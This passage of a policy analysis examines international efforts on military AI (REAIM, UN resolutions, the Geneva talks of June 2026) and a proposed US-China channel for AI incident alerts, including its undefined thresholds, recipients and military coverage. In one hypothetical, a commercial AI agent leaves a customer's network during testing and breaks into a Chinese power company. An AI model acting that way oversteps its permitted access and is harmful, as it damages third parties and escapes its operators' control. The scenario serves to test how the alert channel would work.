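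CFR's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* argues that middle powers should carry REAIM forward regardless of how much the United States and China take part. The summits could also take over some of the capacity-building done under the Political Declaration. This is good advice for training and national rules, which a country can improve without the great powers. It is less helpful for confidence-building measures, because a measure between two friendly states cannot prevent a misunderstanding between two hostile ones. But middle powers also have rivals, and a simple agreement between neighbours to notify each other of incidents would be a practical measure for the Nairobi summit to offer.

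### The United Nations process

The Netherlands and South Korea proposed a resolution on military AI at the UN in 2024. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *United Nations adopts Dutch AI resolution* (2024), it was the first UN resolution on the subject. The Dutch government wanted better global agreements and asked, among other things, how states could prevent a new arms race. The draft, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2024), lists 22 sponsors, including the United States.

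The First Committee adopted the text on 6 November 2024, and the General Assembly adopted it on 24 December as resolution 79/239. The United States and Israel voted for it. In the resolution, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle and asked for the report that Guterres published in June 2025. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin found in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that global efforts on AI and security became broader and deeper during 2025.

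In December 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 80/58, which provided for three days of informal talks, by 167 votes to 5. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States and Israel had changed sides within a year, even though the new resolution committed states to nothing beyond the talks.

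A "no" vote at the UN can be hard to interpret. In a separate resolution, the General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems, including those with AI, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, the United Nations reported. Britain, France and the United States voted against it, although all three had promised human control over nuclear decisions in 2022. Their votes are therefore poor evidence that they want machines to make such decisions.

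#### The Geneva exchanges of June 2026

The informal talks took place in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. Klare (2026) describes them in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* as the first UN gathering of governments and non-governmental organisations on this subject. Participants heard about AI decision-support systems and the Maven Smart System, which helped American forces identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Many warned that faster decisions leave less time for human judgement and so raise the risk of unintended escalation.

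The proposals ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary steps. The voluntary steps included exchanging information, which is a standard confidence-building measure, and pledging to keep AI out of decisions involved in killing people. Participants did not agree on any proposal, but they largely agreed that more talks would be useful.

Most of the states present wanted a new UN process, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which any member state can join. Just Security reports that several said such a group should focus on a few subjects, including confidence-building measures. This request is more practical than most in the 2025 replies. A working group could draft a form for incident notices or a list of contact points, whereas another general debate would probably repeat the last one's arguments.

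The United States stayed away. Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, who work for the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, add in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* that Israel and most of the large technology companies in the military market took no active part. Their main complaint is that governments hardly discussed human rights or companies. The lack of discussion about companies also matters for confidence-building, because many military systems depend on commercial foundation models, and a government may be unable to explain a failure to a rival until its supplier has explained it to the government.

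#### The decision left to the General Assembly

UNODA, which organised the exchanges, had to prepare a factual summary for the First Committee's session in autumn 2026. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that governments use the months between the exchanges and the session to consider follow-up steps. It is uncertain whether the committee then set up a working group on military AI. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* covers an autumn resolution on a different subject, so it does not show whether the group was created.

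Many governments wanted to know what would happen to the long-running expert group on autonomous weapons before they committed to a second process. But the conference that would decide this met on 16–20 November, after the First Committee's October session. Supporters of a working group therefore had to choose between acting too early and losing momentum by waiting.

The November conference agreed to work on regulations for autonomous weapons by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers weakened the agreement, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that it leaves open whether the rules will be legally binding. The decision removes one reason for the talks on military AI to wait. It will also keep the same small teams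 of diplomats busy with autonomous weapons for up to two more years, which makes a narrow mandate for any new group more attractive.

### The American, Russian and Chinese positions

**The United States** objects in principle to a UN role. Its delegation explained its vote against resolution 80/58 by warning of "a global governance regime" that would centralise control over AI and American forces. It also argued that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. For similar reasons, the United States opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies at the UN Disarmament Commission in 2026, so the commission could meet only informally.

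These objections, like those Trump's science adviser raised at the Security Council, apply more to binding rules than to an agreement to report accidents. American officials may fear that voluntary measures will later become compulsory. That fear has some basis, since the European measures became stricter between 1975 and 1990. Washington has been less hostile to REAIM than to the UN, according to Just Security, so a proposal for a particular measure might have a better chance at a REAIM summit.

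**Russia** also voted against the resolution but attended the Geneva talks and submitted a working paper. It accepts a dialogue on military AI if all the major powers take part and every decision is made by consensus, but it rejects binding measures. Russian diplomats called REAIM "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of imposing ready-made solutions.

Russia proposed the Disarmament Commission as the forum, arguing that all UN members belong to it and that it has experience drafting recommendations. Just Security calls the proposal perhaps mischievous, since the American position had just kept the commission from meeting formally. Together, Russia's conditions would let an absent United States block the talks. However, Russia has a fair complaint about its exclusion from REAIM. The exclusion is understandable after the invasion of Ukraine, but a process without Russia can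 hardly produce measures that reassure Russia or its neighbours.

**China** voted for the resolution, attended the talks and supported a new UN process. It used the occasion to accuse the United States of weak oversight of its AI companies. In its reply to Guterres, it argued that the UN should play its due role and that all countries should take part in governance. Just Security expects China to be cautious in practice, because quick progress could constrain a military with advanced AI.

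A consensus rule might make the United States and Russia more open to a working group, since each could block a text it disliked. That veto would be a serious drawback for binding rules. It matters less for voluntary measures, because states that want an incident notice can adopt it among themselves even if others prevent the group from recommending it. However, the states that most need the measure might stay out.

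### Regional bodies, UNIDIR and Britain's proposal

Regional organisations have begun to deal with military AI, as Guterres hoped. Defence ministers from the Americas adopted the Mendoza Declaration in Argentina in October 2024. According to Chile, it recommends mechanisms for strengthening mutual trust, for countries to share knowledge and good practices, develop common standards and build up their technology. This is close to an explicit call for confidence-building measures. The declaration followed a workshop that Chile and Costa Rica organised in June 2024 for a dozen Latin American and Caribbean countries.

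In South-East Asia, ASEAN defence ministers adopted a joint statement in 2025 on cooperation in defence AI. Indonesia, an ASEAN member, regards such regional arrangements as building blocks for a global consensus and as a place for more detailed discussion. Neighbouring states also share the borders and waters where a stray drone is most likely to cause an incident, but better contacts within one region do not reassure the United States and China about each other.

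UNIDIR launched a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in Geneva on 17 June 2026, during the informal exchanges. The centre is meant to be a permanent platform for research, dialogue and training. It cannot negotiate for governments, but it can keep experts and records together between meetings and could advise small delegations. UNIDIR then held a two-day Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics. If states create a working group, the centre could host technical discussions that diplomats rarely have time for, such as what an incident report should contain.

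Britain made a broader proposal on 30 November 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and his office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

Incident disclosure is the part that could become a confidence-building measure, depending largely on whether it covers military systems and who receives the reports. A company that reports a faulty model to its national regulator makes the public safer, but foreign militaries learn nothing from the report. The G20 has the advantage of including the United States, China, Russia and India, but getting them to agree on a text will be difficult.

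### Calls and their results

The table includes requests that name confidence-building measures and others that would have much the same effect.

| State or body | Date | Forum | Measure asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and other endorsing states | From February 2023 | Political Declaration | Continued discussions on how states use military AI | A plenary meeting and working groups, then suspension of American efforts |
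| States endorsing the Blueprint for Action | September 2024 | REAIM summit, Seoul | Trust- and confidence-building measures; risk reduction | General wording in the Blueprint |
| Defence ministers of the Americas | October 2024 | Conference in Mendoza | Mechanisms for mutual trust and shared knowledge | Recommendations in the Mendoza Declaration |
| Chile | April 2025 | Reply to Guterres | Exchange of information; consultations on good practice | Guterres listed such measures among states' priorities |
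| France | April 2025 | Reply to Guterres | Confidence-building within a single international process | Talks in 2026, but no agreement there on a process |
| Indonesia | April 2025 | Reply to Guterres | Sharing of policies, lessons and, where appropriate, capabilities | Left to each government |
| Japan | April 2025 | Reply to Guterres | Transparency; human control in all nuclear-weapon states | Japan published its own AI policy |
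| Norway | April 2025 | Reply to Guterres | Publication of national strategies and policies | Norway published its own strategy |
| Pakistan | April 2025 | Reply to Guterres | Endorsement of human control by all nuclear-weapon states | A separate UN resolution with a similar demand passed by 118 votes to 9 |
| UN Secretary-General | June 2025 | Report to the General Assembly | Regional confidence-building measures; a dedicated UN process | Informal exchanges in June 2026 |
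| Several states | June 2026 | Informal exchanges, Geneva | A working group concentrating on subjects such as confidence-building | No consensus; decision left to the General Assembly |
| Britain | November 2026 | Proposal for the G20 in 2027 | Disclosure of AI risks and incidents | Not yet negotiated |

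## The incident channel between the United States and China

The United States and China both declined to sign the REAIM outcome document in February 2026. Seven months later they agreed on a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, a measure that none of the wider forums had produced. Each government devoted one sentence to the channel in its account of the summit. Most of the other public information about it comes from the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

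### From Geneva to the Washington summit

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation came from the National Security Council and the State Department, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese one. The two sides issued no joint statement. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had complained about American restrictions on their technology. The governments planned a second round but did not hold one before Biden left office.

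Presidents Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and that both countries should develop military AI prudently. The United States had already made the nuclear commitment with Britain and France in 2022, so the main change was China's agreement. Biden and Xi did not set up a contact point or a way to check compliance, but both governments published the nuclear commitment, so neither can easily deny having agreed to it.

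Under President Trump, AI became part of the economic talks that Bessent leads. In May 2026, the month of Trump's visit to Beijing, Bessent said the two countries were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead. He wanted to begin with American best practices and values and then "roll those out to the world", which Chinese officials would struggle to present at home as a deal between equals.

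Bessent announced the proposed channel in New York on 20 September, after talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng. *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that it would be a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. China's state news agency, Xinhua, mentioned that the two men had discussed AI but gave no specifics. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out export controls on chips and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. Leaving out chips made an agreement easier, because neither side had to give way on the technology dispute that matters most to both.

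### Two accounts of one agreement

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account on the last day, in a fact sheet titled *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (The White House, 2026). China's list followed on 26 September, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI is the seventh item, between drug enforcement and two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages, which are nearly identical:

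| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They agree on its "establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but China did not use it. The American government uses "super intelligence" and "artificial intelligence" to mean the same technology, so the difference should not cause problems while relations are good. In a dispute, an official who wanted to avoid reporting a faulty image classifier could argue that the fault was not an "SI incident" because the system was far from superintelligent.

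The Chinese wording, "agree on the establishment", described the dialogue's progress more accurately than "established". In November Bessent himself said the two countries were still setting it up. Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, so they presumably regard the New York talks as the first.

It is also unclear how firm the agreement on the channel was. On 3 October, a week after the summit, Axios published an interview with Bessent under the headline *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026). Bessent was still assuming that Beijing would agree, according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* (2026). He may have recorded the interview before the summit, or the presidents may have agreed to have a channel while Bessent still had to propose how it would work.

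### The separate memorandum between the armed forces

After its eight numbered items, China's list adds that the two armed forces want to sign a memorandum soon on how to prevent crises and communicate during them. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) also reports this military work separately from the AI channel, and says the two sides will speed it up.

The memorandum would follow similar agreements between the two defence ministries, which have had a telephone link since 2008 and agreed in 2015 on rules for using it in a crisis. The memorandum could improve on those rules, for instance by setting a time limit for answering. It is uncertain whether the two sides have signed it, and they have not said whether it will mention AI.

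### November: Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest description of the plans on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. They had also agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents.

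Preventing misunderstanding is the classic purpose of a confidence-building measure, and Bessent stated it more plainly than Hegseth does anywhere in his AI strategy. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), a Xinhua report, relayed Bessent's sentence about misunderstandings but did not mention the channel. Chinese readers of the state agency therefore know of that aim too.

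Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, as quoted in The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). He counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

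China's account does not include this agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is Xi's own view, not something the two presidents agreed on, and he does not mention military decisions. The longer Chinese-language report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* by 杨 and 王 (2026), has the same sentence. It adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", but it does not mention military AI either.

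The two accounts are compatible. China has called for human control of weapons in its own papers and at the United Nations, so Xi could well have agreed to what Bessent described, and Chinese summaries of such meetings leave out a great deal. Still, a television remark by one side's treasury secretary is much weaker than the Lima commitment of 2024, which both governments published. Bessent's wording is also looser, since an officer who has three seconds to approve a target is "involved" in the decision, though few people would say the officer controls it.

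It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November exchange. The exchange had not yet taken place on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. Bessent had expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance it, and He Lifeng sat in on Xi's talks with Trump, so the two negotiators had an opportunity to hold it. But the Chinese reports on Shenzhen mention no session of the dialogue, only an action plan for the whole relationship that the two sides will draw up and that could include the channel.

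### How the channel would work

The officials' statements leave out most of what a duty officer would need to know.

| Question | What officials have said | Not made public |
|---|---|---|
| Who may send a notice? | Either government, about "its models" | Whether companies must report to their government first; whether a victim may ask for information |
| What counts as an incident? | Something "serious", or affecting national security | Any threshold, list or example |
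| Who receives it? | Nothing | The office, its hours, the language and the technology |
| What must follow? | Nothing | A duty to reply, a deadline, or limits on using the information |
| Are military systems covered? | Nothing | Whether armed forces may use the channel or must use their own |

Suppose an AI agent sold by an American company is testing a customer's network, leaves it by mistake and breaks into a power company in Guangdong. The developer notices first. Washington cannot warn Beijing until the developer tells the government, and the developer has strong reasons to call its lawyers before doing so. Unless each country also has a domestic rule on reporting, companies that are slow to report would delay warnings between the governments.

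Models with downloadable weights make this harder. Suppose a criminal group in a third country uses a Chinese model to attack an American bank. Beijing and the developer may know nothing about it, because the group runs the model on its own computers. The bank has the information, so Washington would have to send the first message, asking Beijing about the attack rather than waiting for a notice. This case should interest both governments, since Bessent attributes China's new concern about safety to the risks of its own open-source models.

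The definition of an incident has changed with each statement. In September the Americans proposed to cover incidents that could affect national security, the summit texts had no qualification, and by November Bessent described them as "serious". A high threshold would keep the channel free for emergencies, but the staff might go years without using it. A low threshold would give them practice, and reporting a few harmless faults every month would also show each side what an ordinary notice from the other looks like, making an unusual one easier to recognise.

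The choice of recipient matters because Bessent and He Lifeng are economic officials and neither commands troops. In the power company example, the receiving office would have to reach China's cyber security agency within minutes. Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so one of the two offices will nearly always be outside normal working hours. The channel therefore needs a staffed duty desk, not just a colleague's phone number.

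The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, negotiated within months of the Chernobyl disaster, is a useful precedent for what must follow an incident. The United States and China both belong to it. It obliges a country to report the time, place and nature of an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and to name an authority that is always available. Reporting is compulsory for reactor accidents but voluntary for accidents with nuclear weapons, and a similar distinction between civilian and military accidents might suit AI.

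#### Whether military systems are covered

The AI channel appears to exclude military systems, since treasury officials negotiated it and the two armed forces have their own memorandum. This is an inference, as neither government has said so, and the term "AI incidents" is broad enough to include a drone or a command system.

This arrangement could leave an AI accident unexplained. If a software fault made an uncrewed Chinese boat swerve into an American destroyer, the Chinese navy would know about it, but the officials at the AI channel would not. The navy could use the military link, but its officers might have no instructions for explaining an AI failure and no authority to reveal one. China could also give conflicting explanations through the two channels. If it first blamed the software and then the American captain, Washington would probably be more suspicious than if it had heard nothing.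 Adding one sentence to the memorandum would remove much of this risk, if that sentence made suspected AI faults a reason to call and named the office that speaks first.

### The record of earlier hotlines

The presidents of the United States and China have had a direct line since 1998, so more than 25 years of history show how the two countries use such links.

| Date | Event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
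| May 1999 | American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang Zemin does not speak to President Bill Clinton for several days |
| April 2001 | A Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft collide near Hainan | American officials cannot reach their Chinese counterparts for hours |
| October 2020 and January 2021 | American intelligence suggests that China fears an attack | General Li Zuocheng takes two calls from General Mark Milley, who assures him that none is coming |
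| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | China cancels three sets of military talks |
| February 2023 | An American fighter shoots down a Chinese balloon | The Chinese military refuses a call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin |
| December 2023 to September 2024 | Biden and Xi have agreed to restore military contacts | Senior officers talk again, including regional commanders |

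The technology worked in all of these cases, but Beijing was not always willing to talk. The calls of 2020 and 2021 succeeded when staff had arranged them in advance and the caller had reassurance to offer. Calls failed when China had a fresh grievance or an embarrassment of its own. The list is biased, because routine calls that go well rarely make the news and most of the accounts come from Americans who were kept waiting. Even so, the failures are concentrated in sudden crises, which are what hotlines are meant for.

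The Belgrade case is the most worrying precedent for an AI channel. Clinton was calling to apologise for what his government described as a mistake caused by an outdated map, but many people in China did not believe an advanced military could make such a mistake. If the United States blamed an incident on a faulty AI model, it would be asking China for the same trust. If the fault had killed people, a Chinese leader might again prefer not to hear the explanation until public anger had cooled.

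An AI channel also depends on a country deciding to send an incident notice, which mostly means admitting a failure, possibly before anyone else has noticed it. An ordinary hotline does not require that decision; the caller in 2001 or 2023 wanted something from the other side. China has a poor record of answering calls, but neither country has much of a record of volunteering bad news about its technology to the other.

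Written notices could avoid part of the problem. American and Russian centres set up under a 1987 agreement have exchanged thousands of routine messages about missile tests and other arms control matters. A duty officer can acknowledge such a message without asking a general whether to take a call, and nobody loses face by receiving it. The United States and China have not said whether the AI channel will carry calls, written messages or both. Writing seems clearly better for the first notice of an incident, and a call can follow once both sides know its subject.

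### Whether a thin agreement is useful

Supporters of the channel can point out that the alternative was not having one. *Before the first AI crisis*, an analysis by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". Officials who have discussed model testing informally will find a later emergency call less awkward. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Sedensky that other countries might follow the precedent.

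A vague text also has practical advantages, because negotiators can add contact points and thresholds without reopening the agreement, and neither president has to defend a list of concessions. The European measures also began as voluntary notices and gained verification only in 1986. Another advantage is that this agreement, unlike the Political Declaration, joins the two countries with the most capable AI and the most reason to suspect each other.

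Critics of the channel have equally strong evidence. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) describes Xi's visit to Washington as "marked more by pomp than substance". When Trump agreed to the alert system, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open after the Shenzhen meeting. *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (PBS News, 2026) says each country sees the other as the problem on AI safety. This makes it tempting to treat an incident notice as an admission of fault.

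The agreement may also do harm by appearing to solve the problem. Officials who believe a channel exists may put less effort into the military memorandum. In a crisis, they may also be alarmed by the other side's silence, as in the stray drone example, when the reason for it is that nobody has installed the line.

The stronger case at present is that the agreement could be useful but isn't yet. It could work while remaining short and voluntary. A workable one-page version would include two offices, a form with five questions, a promise to acknowledge every message within an hour and a weekly test. None of that would reveal how either country's models work or slow their development, so Trump's objection to guardrails does not apply. If a year passed with none of it in place, that would be hard to explain except by a lack of interest.

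Even a rough arrangement between treasury officials could help with civilian incidents such as the break-in at the power company, because the two sides would usually have hours or days to work out what had happened. Military incidents leave less time and involve people who are not part of these talks. In those incidents, the military memorandum matters more than the AI channel, and the Chinese military's willingness to answer matters most.

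Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time before the end of 2026, in Miami, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). By then, each government should at least know which office in the other's capital would receive an alert.
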